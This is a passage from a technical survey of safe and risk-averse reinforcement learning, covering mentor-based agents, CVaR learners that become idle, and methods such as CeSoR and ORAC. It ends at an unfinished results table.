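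In general this is impossible. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks the mentor at a vanishing rate, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. For example, suppose situations fall into 10,000 equally common types, and knowing the correct action for one type doesn't help with any other. Each wrong action adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that acts a million times but asks only 1,000 times has to guess for at least 9,000 of the types. If about half its guesses are wrong, it makes about 450,000 wrong choices, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

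The agent can succeed under two further assumptions. The mentor's policy must be simple enough that an agent could learn it if all mistakes were recoverable, and the mentor's action in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar situations.

The agent then runs a standard learning algorithm that predicts the mentor's choice. It asks for help at random from time to time, which gives the algorithm feedback and keeps wrong predictions rare. It also asks whenever its situation is too far from every situation in which the mentor has demonstrated the action it is about to take. This limits the harm from each wrong prediction, because the agent copies an action only from a similar situation.

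Both the total regret and the rate of asking go to 0, but the rate can fall extremely slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the 2024 bound on the rate is T^(−1/(4n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. This bound falls to 10% after a million steps with one dimension, and after 10^42 steps with ten. It covers the hardest cases, so a real agent might need far less help, but the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that an agent will become independent in any practical amount of time.

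The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues improves the bound on the rate to T^(−1/(2n+2)), which reduces these figures to 10,000 steps and 10^22. More importantly, it adds ordinary reward and shows that an agent can both avoid permanent mistakes and earn well without resets, a question the 2024 paper had left open. It measures regret against what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that enters a trap accumulates regret for the rest of the run.

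Kosoy had earlier proved a stronger result in a narrower setting, where the agent knows that the truth is one of a finite list of hypotheses about the world and its advisor. The agent takes an action only if the advisor might take it under every hypothesis that the agent still considers plausible, and otherwise delegates the choice to the advisor. If the advisor never enters a trap and has some minimum chance of taking the best action, the agent approaches the best possible performance, even if most of the advisor's choices are mediocre. The number of delegations grows with the fourth root of the planning horizon, so planning 10,000 times further ahead requires about ten times as many. However, the bound also grows quickly with the number of hypotheses.

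### Staying close to a known policy

Many organisations already have a policy that works tolerably well, such as a treatment plan or control program. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) uses such a baseline to limit the reward lost to exploration. The agent's expected total reward must never fall below a set share, say 90%, of the total the baseline would have reached by then.

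Suppose the baseline earns 1 point per step and an experiment might earn nothing for 50 steps. If the agent runs the baseline for 450 steps first, it will have at least 450 points after 500 steps, or 90% of the baseline's total, so it can run the experiment without breaking the limit. The algorithm makes a check like this before each stage of learning. It proposes a policy based on optimistic estimates, runs it if a cautious estimate of the total meets the limit, and otherwise runs the baseline. Garcelon and colleagues prove regret bounds showing that the limit doesn't prevent the agent from learning.

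The check limits lost reward but does not protect against traps. The theory assumes that every policy eventually reaches every situation, so the agent can always recover. Garcelon and colleagues point out that an action can look safe for one step and still lead to a situation where even the baseline performs badly. The baseline also has to earn something. If the baseline is to do nothing for 0 points, 90% of its total is still 0, and the agent never builds up the surplus it needs to try an action that might lose points.

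*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) assumes no mentor, but the agent can always abstain for a reward of exactly 0. If it commits instead, it follows an existing policy that can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows that committing is beneficial in familiar situations, and that the reward for committing changes only gradually as situations become less familiar. It experiments within a trusted region around familiar situations and stops committing wherever it finds evidence that committing is harmful. The region is larger when the agent has more time to learn.

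Liaw and Plaut prove that if situations can be arbitrarily unfamiliar, an agent that always commits on its first round can have infinite expected regret. Caution helps when situations keep coming from a fixed distribution. Regret then grows more slowly than T, although the bound again worsens rapidly with the number of dimensions. If every situation is far from anything familiar, the two-button problem returns. Committing might yield 1 every time or cause an enormous loss, and the agent can't find out which without risking the loss. They conclude that the agent should always abstain in this case.

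### If the default isn't safe

All of these methods rely on a person, policy or idle action that is already acceptable. Ebtekar and Cohen make the general point that an agent can't guarantee safety on its own in a fully general environment. The table gives my qualitative reading of each result when the default it relies on fails.

| Result | What it relies on | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
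| Cohen and Hutter | a mentor who avoids disasters | The agent may follow a reckless mentor into one. With no mentor, its options can all tie at 0. |
| Kosoy | an advisor who never enters traps and sometimes acts optimally | The agent treats the advisor's fatal actions as safe, or never tries the best action. |
| Plaut and colleagues | a mentor whose advice carries over to similar situations | Doing as well as a dangerous mentor counts as success. With no mentor, the agent has to guess. |
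| Garcelon and colleagues | a baseline that earns something, and no traps | The agent can't afford experiments, or one experiment ruins it. |
| Liaw and Plaut | an idle action that always pays 0 | Every abstention carries a risk of its own. |

A mentor can be too cautious as well as too reckless. If the mentor never touches either button, an agent that copies the mentor has no regret by the standard Plaut and colleagues use, although it earns nothing. Kosoy's condition that the advisor sometimes takes the best action excludes such a mentor. In 2024, Plaut and colleagues acknowledge the problem of reckless mentors, and suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no almost always safe mentor exists for it. That advice assumes that going without the application is acceptable, which regulators also have to decide about an untested drug.

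The mentor also has to be available. In these models the mentor responds within the same time step, whereas a driver taking over a car at speed may need several seconds, and the car must do something in the meantime. Liaw and Plaut add that supervising every deployed system may be impractical. But the mentor doesn't need to recognise every danger. Cohen and colleagues argue that a person may never stumble into a complicated disaster even if they couldn't identify it in advance, so letting the mentor act can be safer than relying on them to spot and veto bad actions.

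The assumption that the agent has a harmless idle action is the easiest to overlook. If idling is also risky, as it is for the car stopped in a motorway lane, the agent can no longer handle unfamiliar situations simply by abstaining. It has to compare the risk of acting with the risk of idling, and it cannot measure either risk without being exposed to it.

Impact measures, which penalise an agent for side effects, often rely on the same assumption. Many compare the world after the agent acts with the world if it had done nothing. This works well for a cleaning robot that might break a vase, because an untouched room is a reasonable standard. But if a surgical robot has already made an incision, doing nothing means leaving the patient to bleed, and such a measure would count closing the wound as a large side effect.

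## Training experiments in which risk-averse agents stop trying

Most training simulators don't have the traps described in the last section, because they restart after every run and the agent can fail as often as it needs to. Some risk-averse agents still give up in these simulators. The best-documented case comes from Greenberg and colleagues, who named the problem "blindness to success" and traced it to how CVaR learners select the runs they learn from.

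### The Guarded Maze

The main test is a small simulated maze. The agent starts at a random point in the lower left and can step left, right, up or down, with a small random error in each move. It observes only its own position. It earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. A run ends when the agent reaches the target or after 160 steps. An agent that reaches neither the target nor the guard therefore scores −32, whether it stands still or wanders.

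Two routes lead to the target. The short one crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of runs and deducts a random number of points, 32 on average. Most deductions are smaller than this, but a few are far larger. Crossing the zone loses the agent 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points on average, less than it would lose for the extra steps on the long route. The short route therefore has the better average return, but the long route has the better CVaR at α = 0.05.

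| Training method | Learned behaviour | Average return | CVaR, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | takes the short route | 4 | −63 |
| Standard CVaR learner | never reaches the target | −32 | −32 |
| Repaired CVaR learner (CeSoR) | takes the long route | 2 | −7 |

A rough calculation comes close to the −63. The worst 5% of short-route runs are the worst quarter of the runs with a guard, and the penalty in those runs averages about 76 points. A short-route run without a guard scores about 10, so the CVaR should be near 10 − 76 = −66.

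Idling has by far the lowest average return. Its CVaR is 31 points better than the short route's and 25 points worse than the long route's. At this α, an agent that could choose only between idling and the short route would be right to idle. But the long route was also available and scores well above idling on the standard learner's own objective, so the learner's idleness was a training failure.

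### How the learning signal vanishes

The standard learner is a policy-gradient method from 2015. In these experiments it updates the policy after each batch of 400 runs, as follows:

1. Sort the 400 returns and find the 20th worst, which estimates the 5% quantile.
2. Discard every run with a higher return.
3. For each remaining run, subtract the quantile from the return. The result is zero or negative.
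4. Make the actions in that run less likely, in proportion to the shortfall.

The learner therefore learns only what to avoid. This works well at first. About 70% of the untrained agent's runs reach the target by the short route and about 10% by the long one, and some of the worst runs incur heavy penalties. If the quantile is −40 and a run with a guard returned −90, the shortfall is 50 points, and the learner makes the actions that led to the guard less likely. This makes other actions more likely, including those of the long route. By about the 15th batch, up to half of all runs took the long route.

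By then, however, the worst 20 runs had changed. After about ten batches, they were mostly runs that had reached neither the guard nor the target, and in most batches all 20 returned −32. In those batches the quantile was also −32, so every shortfall was zero and so was the update. Up to 200 runs in a batch had succeeded by the long route, but the learner discarded them all in step 2. Greenberg and colleagues found no long-route run among the worst 5% in any batch.

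The policy kept changing for a while, which the paper attributes mostly to momentum, a feature of the optimiser that carries part of earlier updates into later ones. The earlier updates had pushed the agent away from the guard, and momentum kept pushing it the same way. By the 30th batch, about 90% of runs reached neither the guard nor the target. The final policy resembles the successful one in the lower left of the maze, where both steer away from the guard, but it is useless in the upper part.

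Greenberg and colleagues say a policy has a tail barrier of width b if the worst fraction b of its returns are all the same. If b is greater than α, a very small change in the policy leaves the worst α of returns unchanged, so the learner finds no direction that improves its score, even when a large change would improve it greatly. In the maze, b reached 0.9 and α was 0.05.

Barriers are likely wherever rewards come in fixed amounts, such as a capped step cost or a standard penalty for a crash. Earlier analyses often missed them because they assumed that returns vary continuously. The problem also occurs outside policy gradients. Greenberg and colleagues used CVaR to train a distributional learner, which estimates the whole range of returns for each action, and it too ended at −32 on both measures.

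### Why larger batches and warm starts did not help

A learner behind a barrier can still escape by luck. With b = 0.25, for example, about 100 of the 400 runs in a batch should lie on the barrier. If fewer than 20 did, the estimated quantile would be above the barrier, the barrier runs would have a shortfall, and the learner would start to make them less likely.

Greenberg and colleagues prove that the probability of this happening at least once in n batches of N runs is at most

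n × exp(−2N(b − α)²).

The proof bounds the chance of a lucky batch. The same bound applies to each batch until a lucky one occurs, because the policy doesn't change before then. Their example uses a million batches of 400 runs, with b = 0.25 and α = 0.05. The exponent is −2 × 400 × 0.2² = −32, and exp(−32) is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Multiplying by a million gives about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸, consistent with their stated bound of 10⁻⁷.

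Larger batches make escape less likely, because the batch size N appears in the exponent of the bound. With 4,000 runs per batch, the learner would see 200 runs, instead of 20, that return −32. The bound is much weaker for narrow barriers. With b = 0.10 and 400 runs per batch, the bound on the chance of escape is 13.5% per batch, and over eight batches it exceeds 1, so it is uninformative.

A warm start, in which the agent first trains without risk aversion, didn't help either, because it taught the agent the short route. Later CVaR training can teach the agent to avoid that route, but by then the agent hardly ever tries the long one, so it has no successes to learn from.

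### Relaxing caution while rehearsing danger

Greenberg and colleagues call their repaired method CeSoR (Cross-entropy Soft-Risk). It changes both what the learner keeps from each batch and which conditions the agent trains in.

The first change relaxes the risk level early in training. At batch m of M, the learner uses

α′ = max(α, 1 − (1 − α) × m / (0.8M)).

In the maze, training lasts M = 250 batches. α′ starts at 1, falls to 0.525 by batch 100 and reaches 0.05 at batch 200. While α′ exceeds the barrier's width, the learner trains on some successful runs and the signal doesn't vanish. The last 50 batches use the intended objective.

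The second change over-samples dangerous conditions. A separate sampler controls how likely a guard is to appear and how much it charges on average. After each batch, the sampler shifts both settings towards the conditions in the runs with the lowest returns, so it needs no prior information that guards are harmful. A fifth of each batch always comes from the original maze, in case the dangerous conditions change as the agent improves. The learner also weights each run by how much more or less common its conditions are in the original maze than under the sampler, so that over-sampling doesn't distort the objective.

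Neither change works alone in the maze. With the sampler but a fixed α of 0.05, the agent still learns only from the worst 5% of runs, so it misses the successful ones as before. With the relaxed α but no sampler, it does learn from the successful runs, but it is nearly risk-neutral at first and learns the short route. By the time α′ has tightened, it no longer samples the long route. The combined method learned the long route but gave up 2 points of average return.

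It isn't obvious why the sampler preserves caution, since exact weighting would cancel the over-sampling on average while α′ is 1. Greenberg and colleagues keep the weights between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability, so some of the extra danger probably remains in training. Once α′ starts to fall, the sampler also gives the learner more runs with heavy charges to learn from.

In their other two experiments, the standard CVaR learner was over-cautious but not idle. In one, a driving game, the agent follows an erratic car for 30 seconds. The leading car chooses an action 20 times per run and brakes hard with probability 0.002 each time, so about 4% of runs contain an emergency stop. With α = 0.01, the standard learner stayed too far behind and still scored worse on CVaR than the risk-neutral agent. CeSoR kept a moderate distance, avoided the risk-neutral agent's rare collisions, and cut the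 CVaR cost by 28%.

The other agent allocates computer servers to incoming requests. Each run lasts an hour, and demand suddenly doubles about once every 72 runs. The standard learner cautiously ran eight servers all the time. CeSoR ran five and added more when demand rose. Its average cost was a third lower than the standard learner's, and its CVaR cost, the measure the standard learner was trained to minimize, was 17% lower.

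The team that designed CeSoR also ran these tests. The method requires at least partial control over the training conditions. Designers sometimes have that control outside a simulator, for example when they can choose the roads and hours in which a self-driving car collects its data, but they do not have it when they are limited to a fixed set of recorded data.

### Later repairs to the vanishing signal

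Several later methods let the learner use every run without controlling the training conditions. Return capping, which Mead and colleagues proposed in 2025, replaces each return above a fixed cap with the cap and then maximises the average. According to Luo and Delage, the cap should equal the α-quantile of the best CVaR policy's returns.

With a cap of −5 in the Guarded Maze, an idle run still scores −32. The short route averages about −9, because good runs count as −5 while heavy charges count in full. The long route averages just below −5. An idle agent therefore improves its score by reaching the target on either route, and improves it more by taking the long one, so the barrier disappears. However, the designer has to know or estimate the cap before finding the policy that defines it.

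Luo and Delage's own method is the quantile objective described earlier. After each step, the learner compares the reward plus the estimated value of the next situation with its current estimate of a quantile. At the 5% quantile, an action gets a weight of +0.05 if the result is above the estimate and −0.95 if it is below. Success now has some effect on learning, though much less than failure.

They compared the methods on a similar maze in which one cell on the short path gives a highly variable reward. Each update used only 20 runs, so at α = 0.1 a standard CVaR learner learned from only the worst two. It failed to learn a reasonable policy, which they attribute to a flat tail. Return capping reached high returns, but in some repetitions it didn't settle on the long path. The quantile method settled on the long path quickly and stayed there.

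In a simulated moon landing, the reward for landing on the right half of the ground was noisy. Only the quantile method learned to land on the left almost every time. In the third task, balancing a pole on a cart with noisy rewards in one region, the standard CVaR learner did learn to avoid the noise, though slowly, so a CVaR objective doesn't always lead to blindness.

Two other methods did less well. Kim and Min (2024) train a predictor of whether a run will end in the worst α fraction of outcomes and reweight the rewards accordingly. Their method earned some reward in the maze before failing, and learned no reasonable policy for the moon landing. Luo and co-workers (2024) mix a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one, which helps mainly when the cautious and risk-neutral actions are the same in most situations.

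Luo and Delage have not proved that their quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point. The designer can reduce the weight on the quantile signal to zero during training, which leaves an ordinary CVaR learner at the end.

### When the limit is too tight

In other experiments, the agent is too cautious to act or explore, and a better learning signal alone would not help. In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to cross a narrow, slippery bridge on a 20-by-20 grid. Each move has a 4% chance of going in a random direction, and a run ends when the agent reaches the goal, enters an unsafe cell or uses up its 400 steps.

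The agent starts with prior beliefs about where each action leads and updates them from experience. It chooses only among actions for which a cautious estimate of the risk over the next two steps is below a limit set by the designer. If no action qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest expected risk. Mitta and colleagues varied both the limit and the quality of the prior beliefs. The table shows their averages over ten agents, converted to percentages of runs.

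| Prior beliefs | Risk limit | Crossed | Entered an unsafe cell | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 81% | 11% | 8% |
| None | 1% | 34% | 28% | 38% |
| Weak | 1% | 77% | 0.1% | 23% |
| Accurate | 1% | 81% | 3% | 16% |
| Accurate | 0.33% | 84% | 0.2% | 16% |
| Weak, with diagonal moves | 1% | 4% | 3% | 94% |
| Weak, with diagonal moves | 33% | 89% | 8% | 3% |

For the agent with no prior beliefs, tightening the risk limit from 33% to 1% reduced crossings and more than doubled the rate of disasters, even though Mitta and colleagues gave it 1,500 runs instead of 500. They explain that the agent judged every action near a hazard too risky, so it chose one at random. If that action did no harm, it looked slightly safer than the others, so the agent repeated it whenever it returned to that cell. In one experiment that action was "stay", so the agent remained in the cell until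 it slipped out.

In a simplified calculation, a single harmless "stay" is enough to make the agent stop moving. Suppose an action could leave the agent in any of five cells, one of them unsafe, and the agent starts by considering all five equally likely. Every action then has an estimated risk of 1 in 5. After one harmless "stay", the estimate for staying falls to 1 in 6, while the others remain at 1 in 5. From then on the agent stays, and learns nothing about the other actions. On slippery ground, it can still slide into the hazard.

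With accurate prior beliefs, the agent crossed in 84% of runs under an even stricter limit of 0.33%, and it almost never entered an unsafe cell. The task can therefore be done under a 1% limit, even though that limit was too tight for the agent without prior beliefs. Loosening the limit also worked, but it caused more disasters. For the agent with weak beliefs and diagonal moves, it added about 427 crossings and 24 disasters over 500 runs.

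Mitta and colleagues call the repeated "stay" degenerate behaviour. They distinguish it from cases in which the agent never tries a good action because the action's estimated risk exceeds the limit, which they regard as the method working as intended. That is reasonable if the designer chose the limit knowing what it would exclude. The result with diagonal moves suggests that this is hard to know, since adding four actions to the same task turned a workable limit into one under which 94% of runs achieved nothing.

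Limits on average cost can produce idleness in another way. A common training method subtracts λ × cost from the reward and adjusts the weight λ after each batch, by an amount proportional to the measured cost minus the limit d. If an inexperienced agent crashes in 30% of runs, each crash costs 1, and d is 0.01, λ rises by 0.29 units per batch. Once λ is high enough, the agent idles, its cost is 0, and λ falls by only 0.01 units per batch. Ten batches of crashes take 290 batches of idling to undo, during which the agent gets no practice. With d = 0.1, it would take 20 batches, and with d = 0, λ would never fall.

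This calculation shows how a tight limit can keep an agent idle for a long time, but not how often this happens in practice. A later study put a cost limit on a version of the Guarded Maze and addressed the resulting inaction with ORAC, a method that explores more optimistically.

### When caution grows with unfamiliarity

Designers can also let an agent adjust its own caution. Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, set α in each situation according to how familiar it is to the agent. They train one network to predict the output of another, fixed network, and the prediction error u is large in situations the agent has rarely visited. The agent uses α = exp(−u), so it is almost risk-neutral in familiar situations, where u is near 0, and uses α = 0.14 when u = 2.

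The rule often helped. On a simulated walking course with obstacles, agents using it had between a quarter and a seventh as many falls as other agents, with similar returns. On a four-legged robot called Ant, with randomly varying friction and weight, their returns were at least 14% higher than those of agents with a fixed α or no α.

When Schubert and colleagues held Ant's friction and weight constant, however, only some of their five training runs learned to walk well. The poorer runs had lower values of α, and they conclude that excessive caution was impeding exploration. This is plausible because an agent that avoids unfamiliar situations doesn't learn about them, so it stays cautious in them. But an agent that failed to explore for some other reason would also have met unfamiliar situations later and shown a low α. Five runs aren't enough to tell whether the caution caused the poor exploration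 or resulted from it.

On another walking robot, the cautious agents fell less often early in training, but their returns rose more slowly than the risk-neutral agent's. The adaptive rule closed almost a third of the gap between a fixed α of 0.25 and risk-neutral training. Schubert and colleagues recommend combining it with separate methods that encourage exploration.

### Idleness without risk aversion

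A risk-neutral agent can also learn to do nothing if the penalties for trying arrive before the rewards. Suppose a task takes ten steps, each costing 1 point, and finishing earns 100. The agent can quit at any point for no further reward. Finishing every time would return 90. An untrained agent might carry on with probability p = 0.5 before each step, which gives it about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finishing. Its average return is

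100p¹⁰ − (p + p² + … + p¹⁰),

which is about −0.9 at p = 0.5. Raising p slightly adds more in step costs than in prizes, so an agent that adjusts p in small steps learns to quit sooner. Trying harder starts to pay only above p = 0.55 or so, and the average return becomes positive only at about 0.68.

Starting with α′ = 1, as CeSoR does, would not help here because that is risk-neutral training. It helped in the Guarded Maze because the untrained agent already reached the target in about 80% of runs. When success is rare at first, the agent needs a reward for partial progress, an easier version of the task, or demonstrations.

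Risk-neutral agents can also fail, by taking too many risks. In the bridge experiment, ordinary Q-learning entered an unsafe cell in 66% of runs and crossed in only 28%. Mitta and colleagues point out that all their cautious agents except the one with no prior beliefs and a 1% limit learned faster, because they survived long enough to find the bridge.

### Telling a stuck learner from a cautious one

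An engineer can detect a flat tail, the easiest sign to check, by counting how many runs in each batch contribute a non-zero amount to the update. In the Guarded Maze, this number fell to zero after about ten batches. A second check compares the success rate of the whole batch with that of the runs the learner uses. In the maze, up to 50% of the runs in a batch succeeded, but none of the runs the learner used did.

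Identical returns and a zero learning signal show that an agent has stopped learning, but not that idling is a mistake. If idling always returns 0, an idle agent will have both even when idling is the best policy under its objective. To find out whether it is, the engineer has to compare idling with an active policy.

| Test | Stuck learner | Truly cautious agent | Agent short of information |
|---|---|---|---|
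| Score idling and a good active policy on the agent's objective, using the true odds | active policy wins | idling wins | active policy wins |
| Restart training from the active policy | should stay active | should drift back to idling | may stay active as data arrive |
| Give the agent accurate odds, same objective and limit | still idles | still idles | starts acting |

The first test is the most direct, but it requires a good active policy. In the Guarded Maze, the designers knew that the long route existed, but in a new task an engineer may have to write an active policy by hand or train one with a different method. Failing to find a better policy is weak evidence that idling is best, because the search may have stalled for the same reason the agent did.

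The starting policy matters in the second test. Greenberg and colleagues' warm start began on the short route, which scores worse than idling on CVaR, so an agent that switched to idling would have been following its objective. A fair test would begin on the long route.

Loosening α or the limit is less informative because it can get any of these agents moving. It changes what the cautious agent is trying to achieve, gives the stuck learner a signal, and lets the uninformed agent try actions it had ruled out. Loosening α for only part of the training and then restoring it is more informative, because it shows whether the agent stays active under the original α.

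Returns alone can also mislead. Luo and Delage measured how much the agent earned and how often it took the long path or landed on the quiet side. They left out Ant and another simulated robot because some agents earned high returns while wandering near the starting point, which made it hard to tell whether an agent was being cautious.

Finally, the engineer can repeat the training with different random seeds, which determine the chance events in each run. If the objective favours idleness, successful training should produce an idle agent every time. If some runs learn to act and score better on the same objective, as some of the Ant runs learned to walk, then the idle runs got stuck. If every run ends up idle, that is weaker evidence that the objective favours idleness, since a barrier as wide as the one in the Guarded Maze would stop nearly all of them from learning to act.

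## Training experiments that explore optimistically and act cautiously

Several agents in the last section stayed idle because their caution also determined which data they collected. But an agent can take risks in training that its final policy avoids, just as a pilot practises stalls at a safe height to avoid them in ordinary flight.

Many learning algorithms let an agent explore optimistically during training and act cautiously afterward. An off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning, can learn about one policy from data that another policy collected, so the designer can use an exploration policy during training and keep a separate target policy for later use. CeSoR relies on a similar split when it over-samples guards.

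The exploration policy usually follows optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means treating a little-known action as if it were about as good as the data allow. If the action turns out badly, the agent lowers its estimate and stops taking it. As earlier examples showed, an agent that is too pessimistic about an action avoids it, and so doesn't collect the data that would correct its estimate.

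An agent can be cautious and optimistic at once because the two attitudes concern different kinds of uncertainty. Experience can teach the agent how often guards appear, but not whether one will appear in a given run. The agent can therefore be optimistic about how often guards appear while it is still learning this, and pessimistic about its luck in any given run. Researchers have built such agents by raising the agent's estimates of its worst returns, giving it a separate exploration policy, or combining optimism about reward with pessimism about cost.

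### Raising the estimate of the worst returns

Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, apply optimism to CVaR itself. For each action in each situation, their agent estimates F(x), the probability of a return of x or less. For every x below the highest possible return, it then replaces F(x) with

max(0, F(x) − c/√n),

where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that situation and c sets the strength of the optimism. This takes a share c/√n of the probability away from the worst returns and gives it to the highest possible one. The agent chooses the action with the best CVaR under the altered distribution. It treats an untried action as certain to give the highest return, so it tries it, and as n grows the estimate approaches the ordinary CVaR.

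In the invented example from the start, acting has a 1% chance of disaster, and CVaR at α = 0.05 ranks idling best. Suppose the agent knows the reward for idling, and the outcomes it has seen from acting match the true odds. With c = 0.1, it still moves 1% of the probability after 100 tries, enough to remove the disaster from its estimate, so acting scores +10. After about 336 tries and three or four disasters, the score falls to 0 and the agent switches to idling. Optimism delays the switch here but doesn't prevent it, and with c = 1 it would take about 33,600 tries and 336 disasters.

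Keramati and colleagues prove that the altered estimates converge when the agent evaluates a fixed policy in an environment with finitely many situations and actions. If c is large enough, then with high probability the estimates are at least as high as the true CVaR at every risk level. The proofs don't cover an agent that improves its policy as it learns, and they don't bound how much data an agent needs.

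The experiments compared this agent with others that explored by occasionally choosing an action at random, all at α = 0.25. In one task, a machine passes through 25 stages, and at each stage the agent either replaces it, which ends the run, or keeps it. Replacement costs about 22 at the first stage and 10 at the last. Keeping the machine beyond the last stage costs 8 on average, but the cost varies widely, so the best CVaR policy is to replace it at the last stage. An agent choosing at random would reach that stage about once in 17 million runs, because it would have to keep the machine 24 times in a row. The optimistic agent quickly learned the best policy. It also learned faster than the others on simulators of HIV treatment and type 1 diabetes.

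In the diabetes simulator, the agent chose an insulin dose after each meal. Keramati and colleagues tuned every method on one simulated patient and tested it on three others. They also counted how often a patient's blood sugar became dangerously high or low during training.

| Simulated patient | Severe episodes, random exploration | Severe episodes, optimistic exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Adult 3 | 11.2% ± 3.6 | 4.2% ± 2.3 |
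| Adult 4 | 2.3% ± 0.3 | 1.4% ± 0.6 |
| Adult 5 | 3.3% ± 0.3 | 1.7% ± 0.6 |

Optimistic exploration roughly halved the harm compared with random exploration, although the two methods' ranges touch for Adult 4. Keramati and colleagues attribute the reduction to faster learning, since the method does not deliberately avoid harm during training. Random exploration is also a fairly weak baseline, because an agent that picks doses at random will sometimes pick bad ones. The researchers recommend the method for settings where some outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic.

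### Separate policies for exploring and acting

Even a risk-neutral agent can explore too cautiously. In an actor-critic method, one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their value. Because critics tend to overestimate, popular methods train two of them and use the lower estimate. The actor can then settle on an action that wrongly looks best under the lower estimate, and vary its actions so little that it never discovers the mistake. Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019) call this "pessimistic underexploration" in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*.

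The agent trains its target policy on the lower of two critics' estimates but explores using a higher one, the critics' average plus a multiple of their spread (half the gap between them). Suppose the critics value action A at 6 and 7 and action B at 4 and 10. The target policy prefers A, because its lower estimate is 6 and B's is 4. If the exploration policy adds twice the spread, A scores 6.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 7.5 and B scores 7 + 2 × 3 = 13, so the agent tries B. The new data bring the critics closer together, and the target policy switches to B only if B is better.

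Ciosek and colleagues keep the exploration policy close to the target policy, which makes training more stable and catastrophic actions less likely. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a variant that puts the optimism into the target policy's objective and reduces that optimism during training so that it doesn't distort the final objective.

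James McCarthy and colleagues extended this approach to risk-averse agents with a cost limit in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They started from an existing method called Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), which maximises reward while keeping the CVaR of cost under a limit. Their own method, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC), trains the target policy in the same way and changes only how the agent collects data. At each step, the agent calculates:

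1. A high estimate of reward. This is the average of two reward critics plus a multiple of the spread between them.
2. A low estimate of tail cost. Several cost critics each estimate the whole distribution of future cost. At each quantile, the agent takes the critics' average and subtracts a multiple of their spread. It then averages the worst fraction α of these quantiles.
3. A price for cost. Training the target policy already produces a weight λ on cost. The exploration policy uses λ plus the low estimate of tail cost minus the limit, or 0 if the result is negative.
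4. A change of action. The agent shifts its usual action in the direction that most increases the high reward estimate minus the price times the low tail cost. The largest permitted shift falls to zero by the end of training.

The second calculation separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Averaging the worst quantiles keeps the agent cautious about luck, and subtracting the critics' disagreement makes it optimistic about what it hasn't learned. Suppose the limit is 5 and a safe route always costs 4. The agent has rarely taken this route, and its two cost critics estimate the tail cost at 4 and 10. Their average of 7 is over the limit, but subtracting twice their spread of 3 gives 1. With λ = 2, the price is 2 + 1 − 5 = −2, which is raised to 0, so the agent explores the route for its reward. If the critics agree that another route has a tail cost of 20, nothing is subtracted and the price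 is 2 + 20 − 5 = 17.

### The cost-limited maze

McCarthy and colleagues tested ORAC on a version of the Guarded Maze with a separate score for harm. The rewards for moving and for reaching the goal are unchanged. The short path has a harm score of 2 without a guard and 20 with one, and the long path always has a score of 4. The agent must keep the average harm in its worst 5% of runs at or below 5.

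With a guard in 15% of runs, the short path has an average cost of 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 4.7, and with a guard in 10% the average is 3.8. A risk-neutral agent with the same limit can therefore take it. The worst 5% of runs on this path all include a guard, so its tail cost is 20 and the risk-averse agent has to avoid it. An agent that takes neither path satisfies the limit with a cost of 0, but its reward is −32. The long path also satisfies the limit and earns a higher reward, so idling is a training failure in this maze.

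| Guard probability | Method | Learned the long path | Average steps to learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | risk-neutral | 0% | – |
| 0.15 | WCSAC | 60% | 308,000 |
| 0.15 | ORAC | 100% | 230,000 |
| 0.10 | risk-neutral | 0% | – |
| 0.10 | WCSAC | 30% | 425,000 |
| 0.10 | ORAC | 80% | 263,000 |

Each percentage comes from ten training runs with different random seeds. If the methods were equally reliable, a difference as large as 6 successes against 10 would occur by chance about 9% of the time, and one as large as 3 against 8 about 7% of the time. Neither comparison is conclusive alone, but both differences are in the same direction, and together they make chance an unlikely explanation.

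The average step counts include failed runs, which McCarthy and colleagues counted as 500,000 steps each. Without these failures, WCSAC averaged about 180,000 steps over its six successes at a guard probability of 0.15, fewer than ORAC's 230,000. At 0.10, WCSAC averaged about 250,000 steps over three successes, and ORAC averaged about 204,000 over eight. ORAC's clearest advantage is therefore that it gets stuck less often.

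ORAC's success fits McCarthy and colleagues' explanation that the stuck agents overestimate the cost of the long path, because ORAC's exploration policy uses a lower cost estimate when its critics disagree.

Both methods fail more often when the guard is rarer. One likely reason, which these results can't confirm, is that the agent takes longer to discover the danger. With a guard in only 10% of runs, the short path looks acceptable at first, so the agent collects most of its early data there. By the time encounters with the guard push it off the short path, its policy may have narrowed so much that it rarely tries the long one.

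In early experiments with the maze, agents got stuck in the upper right corner without exploring the long path enough, so McCarthy and colleagues added 1 point of reward in that corner to draw them along the path. All the results in the table come from the maze with this bonus, so they don't show how often ORAC would find the path without it. A designer would also have to know the solution already to place such a bonus.

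### Small gains on larger tasks

In two tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot problems, a robot must reach a goal (PointGoal1) or press the correct button (PointButton1) while avoiding hazards. In CityLearn, the agent controls a building's temperature for a simulated month and must store energy for random power cuts. The table shows the results over ten seeds. The tail-cost limit was 10 for the robots and 720 for the building.

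| Task and tail | Reward, WCSAC | Reward, ORAC | Tail cost, WCSAC | Tail cost, ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
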